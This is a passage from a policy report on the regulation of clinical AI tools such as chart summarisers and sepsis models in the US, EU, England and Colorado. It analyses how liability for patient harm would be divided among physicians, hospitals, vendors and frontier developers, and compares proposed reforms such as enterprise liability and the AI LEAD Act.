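A small hospital gets some allowance but no exemption. In the explanation published with the rule, HHS said it would consider an organisation's size and resources when judging whether its efforts were reasonable. It would also consider:

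- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or had customised it
- whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination
- whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools

The second of these shows how the two federal rules were supposed to work together. ONC and the HHS civil rights office had coordinated their policies, and HTI-1 required a vendor to state whether its tool used data on race, sex or age. From 28 December, the vendor no longer has to supply this information through the certified software, but the hospital still has to find it out. HHS could reasonably expect less of a small hospital whose vendor had refused to answer. That would protect the hospital from a penalty but would not help a patient the tool treated unfairly.

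The rule is also hard to apply to generated text. A sepsis model has a list of inputs, so someone can check whether race is on it. A chart summariser reads whole notes, and nearly all of them mention the patient's age and sex. Read literally, the rule would bring almost every summariser under the duty, but HHS has not explained what a hospital should then do.

Testing for bias would take a lot of staff time. Suppose a tool leaves an important condition out of 10% of men's summaries and 20% of women's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, a hospital would need about 200 summaries for each sex. Reading them would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. HHS seems very unlikely to demand this of a 25-bed hospital for every tool, so in practice "reasonable efforts" at such a hospital probably means asking the vendor and following up on complaints.

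The rule also doesn't cover a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone, because such a tool does not discriminate. The specific duty to look for risky tools does not extend to scheduling or billing software, where Nong feared oversight was weakest. A double-booking tool like the one in San Francisco could still violate the general ban on discrimination, but the hospital would have had no duty to look for it.

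### The Joint Commission's guidance

The clearest American statement of what a hospital should do for itself is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, voluntary guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI published in September 2025. Besides the confidential incident reporting described earlier, it asks each organisation to set up AI governance, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risks and bias, monitor quality and train its staff.

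The hospital is responsible for most of this work. Before buying a tool, it should ask the vendor how the tool was tested and whether that testing is relevant to its patients. After launch, it should keep checking the tool's performance and report any problems to the vendor, with more frequent checks where a mistake could do more harm. The guidance lets a hospital adjust the work to its circumstances but does not shift any of it to another party.

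The guidance is therefore a reasonable description of good practice at a hospital with an analytics team. A small hospital can save staff time by adjusting the effort to the risk, but it still may not have the 63 sepsis cases needed to notice a large fall in sensitivity. The guidance would be more useful to such hospitals if it specified when they could rely on somebody else's test.

The Joint Commission and CHAI promised playbooks with more practical detail, followed by a voluntary certification. If the Joint Commission made the guidance a condition of accreditation, the requirement would still not cover every small hospital, because many critical access hospitals qualify for Medicare through state inspections rather than Joint Commission accreditation. Courts may still consider the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

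### The European Union

For "high-risk" systems, the EU's AI Act makes the provider responsible for most of the testing and monitoring. The provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. In healthcare, high-risk systems are mainly AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval under EU device law, along with a few listed uses such as sorting emergency patients. This would include much of the software that supports diagnosis or treatment decisions, but might not include a tool that only types up a conversation.

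The provider must show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose, using data suited to the setting where hospitals will use it. Article 72 then requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. These data can come from the hospitals that use the system, so the provider can pool cases from all its customers.

Article 26 gives the hospital, as deployer, a shorter list. It must:

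1. use the system according to the provider's instructions, under the supervision of competent staff
2. make sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, where it controls them
3. monitor the system as the instructions describe
4. stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous
5. keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them

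The hospital does not have to repeat the provider's accuracy test on its own patients. This is much more realistic for a small hospital than the American guidance, but it depends on good instructions. If a provider wrote only "monitor performance regularly", the hospital would have to work out how to do that itself. The act has no general exemption from these duties for small deployers.

A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first and then the authorities. Article 73 gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 days for a death. For AI that is itself a medical device, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and existing device law covers the reporting of injuries.

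Article 25 covers firms further up the supply chain, which American health rules largely do not. A company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and help it needs. This would apply to a frontier developer whose model is part of a medical product, in addition to the act's duties for general-purpose models. The vendor would have a legal basis for demanding, for example, help in finding out why a new version of the model had begun to omit facts.

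Under the same article, a deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that adopted a general chatbot to sort emergency patients could therefore become responsible for the full set of tests and documents. It is unclear whether one doctor's unofficial question to the chatbot would count. Without a committee watching how staff use AI, a small hospital is perhaps the most likely to take on these duties by accident, and it would be the least able to meet them.

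None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the EU's 2026 amendment to the act, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed revising device law so that the act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. If that passes, the arrangement described here may never fully apply to most clinical AI.

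### England's paired safety standards

England has had two matching standards for health software for more than a decade. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Both have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They cover ordinary health IT systems, so a chart summariser is not exempt just because it is not a medical device.

Under each standard, the organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in managing risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation will prevent it, and a safety case, which contains the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer passes its documents to the deploying organisation, which builds on them.

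For the summary that turned "severe" aortic stenosis into "moderate", the work might divide like this:

| Step | Manufacturer, under DCB0129 | Hospital or practice, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the hazard | The summary may misstate how severe a condition is | A clinician may plan treatment from the summary alone |
| Reduce it | Test for changed wording, and link each statement to its source note | Require clinicians to open the source note before a treatment decision |
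| Watch for it | Record complaints from all customers and update the safety case | Record local cases, tell the manufacturer and update the local safety case |

Neither side can treat the other's document as enough. This is a strength, because the manufacturer knows how the software fails and the hospital knows who will be reading the output overnight. But the standards cover hazard management and set no level of accuracy. An organisation can write a thorough hazard log without counting how often the hazard occurs. Neither standard requires an outside body to approve the result, so a weak safety case may go unnoticed.

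A general practice with three doctors is also a deploying organisation, but it rarely has its own safety officer. The integrated care board, the local NHS body that arranges IT for practices, is expected to provide a safety officer's support. One officer can then prepare a safety case for a product that dozens of practices use, and each practice adds its own details. This is the most practical of the arrangements for very small providers because someone is paid to help them carry out their duty. It works less well when a practice buys a note-writing tool by itself, since the board's officer may not know about it.

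American rural hospitals have no equivalent body. The closest equivalent is the larger institution that hosts a small hospital's record system, such as the University of Iowa, but it helps by private agreement and has no duty to do so.

### Colorado's small-deployer exemption

Colorado took the opposite approach and excused small users from part of the work. Its 2024 AI act covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, including those about access to healthcare. Deployers would have needed a risk-management programme and regular assessments of each system's impact.

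A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip these requirements if it used the system only as the developer intended, did not train it on its own data, and gave consumers the developer's assessment. It still had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination.

The conditions make sense because a small user that leaves a product unchanged can add little to a good assessment by the developer, whereas retraining the product creates something new. But employee count is a crude way to find the organisations that need help. A critical access hospital, open day and night, will usually have more than 50 staff and so would have got no relief, even though it may have nobody who can assess an algorithm. An exemption also removes work from the small deployer without assigning the local part to anyone else. The developer's assessment would not have shown whether a clinic's own patients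 were unusual.

A separate exception covered healthcare providers subject to federal privacy law. It applied to AI recommendations that were not high-risk and that required a health professional to carry them out, so much ordinary clinical use might have been outside the act.

The exemption never took effect. Colorado postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. It drops the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, along with the exemption from them.

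### Duties by party

| Rule | Frontier developer | Vendor of the product | Hospital or practice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | None, unless it sells the device | Have evidence that the device works; handle complaints; report events | Report deaths and serious injuries | In force, with a narrower reach since January |
| HTI-1 model cards | None | Supply the 31 entries and manage risks, if its record software is certified | None | Ends on 28 December |
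| US nondiscrimination rule | None | None | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias; size and resources count | In force |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | None | Answer the hospital's questions | Assess, test and monitor each tool | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Help the vendor, under a written agreement | Test, monitor and report | Follow the instructions, supervise, monitor and report | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
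| England's DCB0129 and DCB0160 | None, unless it makes the product | Keep a hazard log and safety case | Keep its own; the local NHS board should support small practices | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 act | None, unless it sells the high-risk system | Give deployers information about the system | Manage risks and assess impact; partial exemption below 50 staff | Replaced before it took effect |

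## Who is liable today when an unchecked model harms a patient?

US rules let a small hospital use a chart summariser it has never tested, but a patient who is harmed can still sue. Suppose a 25-bed hospital buys a summariser from a vendor that built it on a frontier developer's model. The vendor assures the hospital that the tool is accurate, and the hospital does not validate it locally. A physician reads a summary that omits the patient's warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, although a clinic note in the record mentions it. She prescribes ibuprofen, which is risky with warfarin, and the patient has a serious stomach bleed.

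The patient could sue the physician, the hospital, the vendor and the developer, mostly for negligence. The patient would then have to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable person or organisation would have done), and that this caused the injury. The patient could also try suing the vendor and developer for product liability, which concerns defects in the product more than the maker's carelessness.

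### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an unchecked model harmed a patient. In 2026 the trade publication Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from recorded visits. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the publication that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because lawsuits take a long time.

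Decisions about older software are the nearest guide. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. Four of the medical cases show the range:

| Case | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowe v. Cerner | A badly designed screen misled physicians about what they had scheduled | The court let the claim of defective design stand |
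| Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta | The hospital allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope | The plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice |
| Sampson v. HeartWise | Heart-screening software classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal"; the patient died weeks later | The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer |
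| Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates | Someone made a mistake when reprogramming an infusion pump, which gave a lethal dose of morphine | The plaintiffs sued the physicians, a technician and the clinic |

Mello and Guha found that courts seem to treat AI like any other software, so a ruling about a pump's software could influence a later case about a language model. But the 51 decisions they studied can't show how often patients win, because many disputes settle before a judge issues a decision.

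### The physician

Courts generally judge malpractice by what other physicians in the same specialty would have done. Most would have checked the patient's medicines before prescribing ibuprofen, so the claim against the physician is strong. In Sampson, the physicians faced trial on the allegation that they should have questioned the software's result or reached the right answer themselves.

In her defence, the physician can point out that the hospital bought the tool so that she would not have to read every note, and that nothing in the summary showed that a drug was missing. Mello and Guha add that algorithms work better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that a physician should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. This defence is weaker for a missing drug than it would be for an obscure fact in a ten-year-old letter.

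Physicians will find it harder to defend relying on AI text as evidence about omissions spreads. Healthcare Dive describes a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which graders compared primary care notes from 11 commercial AI scribes with notes written by 18 clinicians. The AI notes scored lower in all ten areas, with one of the largest gaps in thoroughness. The study covered visit notes, not chart summaries, but a patient's lawyer could still use it to argue that physicians should expect AI text to leave things out.

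### The hospital

If the physician is an employee, the hospital is normally liable for her negligence too. The hospital can also be negligent in choosing the tool, maintaining it or supervising its use. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training and auditing among a hospital's duties, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of medical liability, argues that the institution's responsibility may be central if it has not validated or monitored a tool. The law professor Sara Gerke told the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025) that hospitals need to validate tools before adopting them, partly to reduce their liability risk.

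The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance could make this claim easier to prove, even though it is voluntary. Palmieri and colleagues, who are legal scholars, explain that courts hold hospitals to a standard of reasonable care and that guidance from reputable organisations helps to define it. In this case the argument might run as follows:

1. The patient's lawyer introduces the guidance, which recommends local testing and continued monitoring.
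2. An expert witness testifies that a reasonable hospital would have followed it.
3. The hospital's records show that it did neither.
4. The jury decides whether that was unreasonable in the circumstances.

The physician could use the same document to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. Palmieri and colleagues think this argument might reduce or remove her liability, although it would not explain why she failed to check the patient's medicines.

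The hospital could reply that many similar hospitals don't test either. In the 2024 survey, only 41% of independent hospitals with predictive AI reported testing most of it for accuracy. This argument would help, but it is not a complete defence to ordinary negligence, because a court can decide that a common practice is careless.

Palmieri and colleagues describe hospitals that cannot comply with the guidance as "in a bind". They note that courts may take limited resources into account, but give no example of a court doing so in an AI case. A judge could accept that a 25-bed hospital cannot run a months-long audit and still ask why nobody spent five hours reading 30 summaries. The judge could also ask why the hospital used a tool it could not check, since a shortage of money is a better excuse for not offering a service than for offering it unsafely. The hospital might answer that physicians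 also miss facts when they read long charts unaided. Mello and Guha think that refusing new technology could itself come to be seen as harmful.

Causation may be a better defence for the hospital than poverty. The patient has to show that a reasonable check would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If the reasonable check is a review of 30 summaries, its chance of revealing the fault depends on how often the tool leaves out a current medicine:

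| How often the tool omits a current medicine | Chance that 30 summaries include at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1 summary in 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 50 | 45% |
| 1 in 500 | 6% |

The chance passes 50% when the fault affects about one summary in 44. Courts don't apply the test this mechanically, and the hospital would also have had to recognise the fault and act on it. But the calculation suggests that a small hospital is most exposed to liability for common faults. A patient harmed by a rare fault, which only pooled data would reveal, would struggle to show that local testing would have helped.

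Mello and Guha advise hospitals to adjust their monitoring according to how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them in time, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A summariser's errors are hard to catch because the reader cannot see what is missing. That would justify more checking than one might expect for an administrative tool.

### The product vendor

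The vendor is an obvious defendant because it wrote the prompt, set the text limit and told the hospital that the tool was accurate. But US courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not tangible. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha describe, the court dismissed defective-design claims, reasoning that algorithms are not products and that liability could conflict with free speech. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against software developers.

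A more recent decision, Garcia v. Character Technologies, favours patients. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge ruled early in the case, which was about a teenager's death, and did not find that the app was defective. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a patient could still argue that a summariser that drops medicines has a similar kind of design fault.

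Even if the court accepts that the summariser is a product, the patient must usually identify what is wrong with its design. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs had to show how and why the error occurred, not just point to it. Most states also require plaintiffs to show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable.

This patient may have a better chance than most because a safer design is easy to describe. The vendor could have copied the medicine list directly from the record instead of relying on the model to mention each drug. But the patient's expert would need the prompt, the input and the model version to prove why the model left out the warfarin. A US court can order the vendor to hand over what it has, but the vendor may not have kept a copy of the exchange or may have replaced the model since.

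The vendor probably could not use preemption, a defence available to some device makers, under which FDA clearance can block certain injury claims in state courts. According to Medical Economics, a Louisiana court considered in Dickson v. Dexcom (2024) whether a particular FDA route for new kinds of device has this effect. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the FDA does not regulate current AI transcription tools as devices. This summariser is probably not a device either, so its vendor would have no FDA clearance to rely on.

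The licence may protect the vendor instead. In Sampson, the developer escaped the ordinary negligence claim partly because its licence left the final decision to the physicians and partly because it was not a healthcare provider under state law. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests that developers could reduce their risk by making clear in marketing and training that a tool only assists medical judgement. That is sensible legal advice, but it does not make the summaries more complete, and it is hard to reconcile with a sales pitch that physicians will no longer need to read the chart.

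The vendor's assurance may matter more to the hospital than to the patient. If the vendor tested the tool badly or not at all, the hospital could try to recover its losses from the vendor for misrepresentation or breach of contract, unless the contract excludes such assurances.

### The frontier developer

The frontier developer is the hardest of the four to hold liable. It never dealt with the hospital or the patient, and somebody else chose the prompt and decided which notes to send. The model could not have mentioned the warfarin if it never received the clinic note, and even if it did, the developer could still blame the prompt. The patient would need to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer was careless in supplying it for this use.

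The developer's terms also push responsibility towards its customers. Under OpenAI's health contract, described earlier, a vendor must test the product for accuracy and tell the hospital about its limitations. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* shows that OpenAI's users agree to evaluate outputs for accuracy, to use them at their "sole risk", and to indemnify the company, which means promising to cover its losses. The patient never agreed to these terms, so they do not by themselves stop the patient from suing the developer. However, they give the developer evidence that checking was the vendor's job and may let it recover money from the vendor afterwards.

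The developer could also argue that someone used the model outside its stated purpose. This argument is stronger if a nurse asked a general chatbot about a drug dose than if a vendor built a summariser under a health contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell versions of their products for healthcare, so they could hardly claim they didn't foresee clinical use.

Stated purposes can be unclear even for specialised products. *How AI should be used in radiology* examined the intended-use statements of 139 commercial AI products. Disclaimers appeared in 56, and the researchers flagged 13 where the disclaimer contradicted what the product claimed to do. Some products, for example, were "not for diagnostic use" but claimed to help with diagnosis. A court might give such a disclaimer little weight, but the study examined only wording, not lawsuits.

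In the Florida chatbot case, the judge let a claim go forward against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, before anyone had proved what Google supplied. A patient could try the same theory against the company that trained the model inside a summariser.

### How contracts move the cost

If the patient wins, the contract between the hospital and the vendor may determine who ultimately pays. Suppose the hospital pays the patient $2 million, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $20,000. The hospital would recover 1% of its loss, even if the vendor's prompt caused the omission. The patient could normally still sue the vendor for the full amount, because the limit binds only the companies that agreed to it.

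Such caps seem common. According to the website stateofai.pages.dev, the law firm Jones Walker found that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at monthly or annual subscription fees. The figure is second-hand and not specific to healthcare, so it is only a rough guide. Foley & Lardner's *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors* warns that caps tied to fees can make cheap tools disproportionately risky. Small hospitals are especially likely to buy cheap tools, whose low fees would mean low caps.

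Other contract terms can leave the hospital with even less protection. Foley & Lardner warns buyers about vendors that exclude liability for AI-generated content. An indemnity could also come with a condition, such as following the vendor's manual. If the manual required the physician to open the source notes, the vendor could argue that relying on the summary alone broke the condition. The hospital could then lose the indemnity when it most needs it, because an omission from the summary does the most harm when nobody reads the original notes.

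Mello and Guha suggest better terms, under which developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. They also want contracts to require minimum insurance and to include an explanation of how the developer validated the model and advice on auditing it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes a move towards higher liability caps for tools that support clinical decisions than for administrative ones, and recommends that the vendor's insurance cover the healthcare provider too. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises providers to seek strong indemnities, because AI errors can lead to missed diagnoses and inappropriate care.

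Mello and Guha thought in 2024 that hospitals could get such terms because developers were competing for contracts and access to patient data. That is plausible for a large system with a legal department and millions of records, but a 25-bed hospital offers little revenue or data and may have no practical alternative to its EHR vendor. Medical Economics (2026) reports that broad disclaimers are standard and that many practices sign agreements without knowing what happens if an AI recommendation contributes to a clinical error.

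Even with a good contract, the hospital would still have its own duties to the patient. The contract would only give the hospital a claim for repayment, which is worth nothing if the vendor is insolvent and uninsured.

### The European Union's new product liability law

From 9 December 2026, the same patient could have a much stronger product claim in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, so courts may have to decide when an updated summariser counts as a new product.

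The directive settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's introduction treats AI system developers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court must consider the product's instructions and foreseeable use. The vendor could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect summary, especially if the vendor warned users to check the notes.

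Several rules would change the position of this patient:

- **Updates.** The vendor remains responsible while it controls the product, which includes having the ability to send updates. If a new model version starts dropping medicines, the vendor cannot escape by showing that the tool was sound when the hospital bought it. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.
- **Evidence.** A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the vendor disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.
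- **Proof.** The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut this.
- **Other people's mistakes.** The vendor's liability to the patient does not shrink because the physician failed to check the notes or the hospital failed to test the tool.
- **Contracts.** No contract can limit or exclude the vendor's liability to the injured patient.

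The last two would make a defence like the one in Sampson much harder, because a licence that leaves the final decision to the physician could not by itself cancel the vendor's liability. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it does not help if nobody stored the prompt and response.

The frontier developer could be liable alongside the vendor, as the maker of a defective component. It would avoid liability if it proved that the vendor's design or instructions caused the defect. In the warfarin case, the outcome might depend on whether the model failed to use a note it had received or the vendor's software never sent the note. If the developer or vendor is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

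A hospital that only uses a finished product is still subject to national negligence law, although it is not the product's manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own tool, as Duke did, could count as a manufacturer in Europe, because the definition covers organisations that develop products for their own use. It is less clear whether a public hospital's use of such a tool would count as the "commercial activity" that the directive requires.

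The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have dealt with some remaining questions of fault. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the withdrawal left gaps that some politicians now want to fill.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

The directive takes effect through national laws, which every member state must have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 states in August and found that only three had finished. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

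| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by August 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

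Some of these states may have acted since August, and the Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but on 4 December Januschewsky found no government bill. Until a country adopts the rules, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

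National laws will also differ a little. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the countries it compares let a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland's draft does not. Researchers have documented omissions in AI summaries for years, so a vendor would struggle to use that defence for the missing warfarin. The defence might work better for a fault that appeared only in a new model.

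Denmark's draft would also let patients claim from a distributor unless the distributor shows that it was not at fault. Patients could then claim from a local firm that resells a foreign summariser. Reed Smith found that draft wording in Finland and Sweden might make it easier for a patient to qualify for the presumptions about complex products. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

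## Which changes to liability law would address the gap?

A company or hospital that has to pay for injuries has a reason to test for the faults that cause them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes this case for holding AI companies liable, and the Trump administration has taken up a similar idea. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks expect existing liability laws to work better than new rules. But under existing law, it is unclear whether the developer, the vendor or the hospital would be liable for a faulty clinical summary. Proposals to change the law would make different parties liable, and some of those parties have far more to gain from testing than others.

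### What testing is worth to each party

In the earlier example, 1,000 hospitals each use the same model to write 1,000 discharge summaries a year, and one summary in 500 contains a dangerous error. Suppose also that one dangerous error in 100 injures a patient, and that each injury costs $500,000 in damages. These last two figures are invented, but quite different figures would still leave a gap between the parties.

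| | One hospital | A vendor that supplies all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | One in 50 years | 20 a year |
| Average cost of injuries per year | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of a thorough test | $25,000 | $117,000 |
| Share of a year's injuries the test must prevent to pay for itself | More than all of them | 1.2% |

The hospital's test is the review of 1,500 summaries described earlier, priced at $100 an hour. The vendor's figure is what Canvas Medical spent on its note-writing tool. Even a hospital that paid for every injury would save money by skipping the 1,500-summary review. But reading 30 summaries costs only about $500 and would pay for itself if it prevented 5% of the year's injuries. Liability could lead a small hospital to do this shorter review, which it can manage anyway.

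These figures assume that every injured patient gets paid. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence filed a claim. If only 2% were paid, the vendor's yearly cost would fall to $200,000, and its test would have to prevent 59% of the injuries to pay for itself. The hospital's cost would fall to $200, so even the short review would lose money. Claims over AI summaries may be rarer still, because a patient may never learn that a summary left something out.

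Vendors and hospitals have reasons to test besides liability, including their reputations and a wish not to hurt anyone. But changing liability law will do little if nobody notices the injuries or connects them with the tool.

### Making the hospital pay

*Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2024) proposes enterprise liability, under which a hospital would be broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system, whoever was at fault. In the warfarin case, the patient could claim from the hospital without working out whether the physician or the staff who set up the summariser had been careless. This would matter most at hospitals whose physicians are independent contractors, because a hospital is not normally liable for a contractor's negligence.

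Price and Cohen want hospitals to adapt AI to their own patients and keep monitoring it, mainly because medical AI performs very differently from place to place, as Epic's sepsis models did, and those differences show up at the hospital. But if a developer keeps secret the information a hospital needs to adapt and monitor a tool, they think the developer should be liable instead.

The exception gives developers a good reason to disclose more but only partly solves the small hospital's problem. A 25-bed hospital could receive every document a vendor has and still see only 50 sepsis cases a year. Under the rule as Price and Cohen summarise it, the hospital would remain liable because it had the vendor's information.

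Such a hospital would probably either buy more insurance or stop using the tool. Insurance protects the patient's compensation, but it removes most of the hospital's reason to check unless the insurer charges careless hospitals more. Giving up the tool would sometimes be the right decision, but it would also deprive patients of something that might catch facts a tired physician misses.

Holding hospitals liable might lead large hospital systems to test more, and small hospitals could then use their results. But liability also gives a hospital a reason to keep bad results private, since a patient's lawyer could use them to show that the hospital knew about a fault. Liability would work better if hospitals could share test results without creating evidence against themselves, much as they can already share incident reports with patient safety organisations.

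Another proposal from legal scholarship would treat the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer as one enterprise that is strictly liable, even if nobody was careless. The patient would not have to prove who was at fault. The three would still have to divide the cost, and a small hospital would be negotiating with much larger companies.

### Making the developer or vendor pay

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Durbin said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The sponsors were mainly worried about chatbots that harm teenagers, but the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce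 Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* notes that the bill also covers AI used in healthcare.

An injured patient could win by proving any one of these, along with the link to the injury:

1. The developer was careless in designing the product.
2. The developer was careless in giving instructions or warnings.
3. The product did not live up to an express promise that the developer made about it.
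4. The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

The bill would very probably cover the case of the missing warfarin, because it applies to software that facilitates decisions, as a chart summariser does. The vendor would count as a developer because it designed the summariser, and its assurance to the hospital that the tool was accurate could support a claim under the third heading. A patient claiming under the first heading would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as most states already require. A court could also infer a defect without proof of the specific fault, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes did not fully explain it. That would help a patient when nobody has kept the prompt and the response.

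The frontier developer could be liable too, even though it never dealt with the patient. But the patient would need to show that the fault lay in the model itself. The bill also has no rule for dividing a claim between two developers, so the vendor and the frontier developer would probably blame each other.

The bill's definition of design includes testing and auditing, so careless testing would count as careless design. The bill does not require tests on each customer's patients, though a court might infer that reasonable testing of a product sold to rural hospitals should include some rural patients. The bill would do less for monitoring, because it judges a design by the risks at the time of sale or distribution. A vendor might not be liable for drift that began later, unless the court treated each update as a new distribution.

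### How the AI LEAD Act treats the hospital

Under the bill, a hospital that only licensed the product would not be liable just for using it. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the hospital from the federal claim at the hospital's request. The hospital would lose this protection if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it in a way that caused the harm. A hospital that built its own tool, as Duke did, would be a developer.

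This would relieve a small hospital of much of the cost but would leave two gaps. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the patient could probably still sue the hospital in state court for negligently choosing or supervising the tool. And if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. A small hospital that bought from a failed start-up could face the whole $2 million claim from the earlier example and be unable to collect from the start-up, despite having a right to recover the money.

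That rule guarantees the patient somebody to sue, and a hospital can check a vendor's finances more easily than the accuracy of its products. But cautious hospitals would buy from the largest vendors, whether or not those vendors had the best products.

A vendor might also try to avoid liability by writing instructions that limit the intended use to summarising charts for physicians who open every source note. A hospital that knowingly let its physicians skip the notes might then have misused the product. The bill limits this tactic because a developer remains liable for a defective product when the misuse is reasonably foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee that some physicians will trust a summary without opening the notes.

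### Could developer liability leave small hospitals without a supplier?

In the invented example, full liability would cost the vendor $10 million a year. If the vendor split this cost equally among the hospitals, each would pay $10,000 more a year, or $10 per summary, which is a large increase for a product that costs little to run. At a 2% claim rate, the increase would be $200 per hospital. Either way, the price rise would mostly replace a cost that injured patients already bear.

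A small hospital brings a vendor little revenue but also few liability claims, so its size alone gives the vendor no reason to refuse it. The vendor might refuse because it doubts that anyone at the hospital will notice faults in the tool. It might also refuse hospitals with unusual patients on whom it has never tested the tool, which could protect patients. A government that wanted small hospitals to have the tool anyway could pay for the missing tests or require large vendors to offer everyone the same terms.

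A more serious objection is that a frontier developer cannot see clinical failures. Liability for an injury it could not have discovered would give it nothing specific to fix. But contracts block some of this information, and liability would give the developer a reason to change them. It could pay hospitals to report cases of suspected harm, or ask vendors for automated error counts. It could also stop serving healthcare, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both built products for it.

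Developers could also bear more liability when the buyer cannot test their product. Price and Cohen's exception for secret information could be extended to cover a lack of cases, so that a vendor selling to a very small hospital would be liable for faults that only pooled data could reveal. The vendor could reduce its liability by showing that someone had tested the product on comparable patients. Hospitals would still be liable for common faults that 30 summaries would expose. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill to protect developers, adjusts liability in this way.

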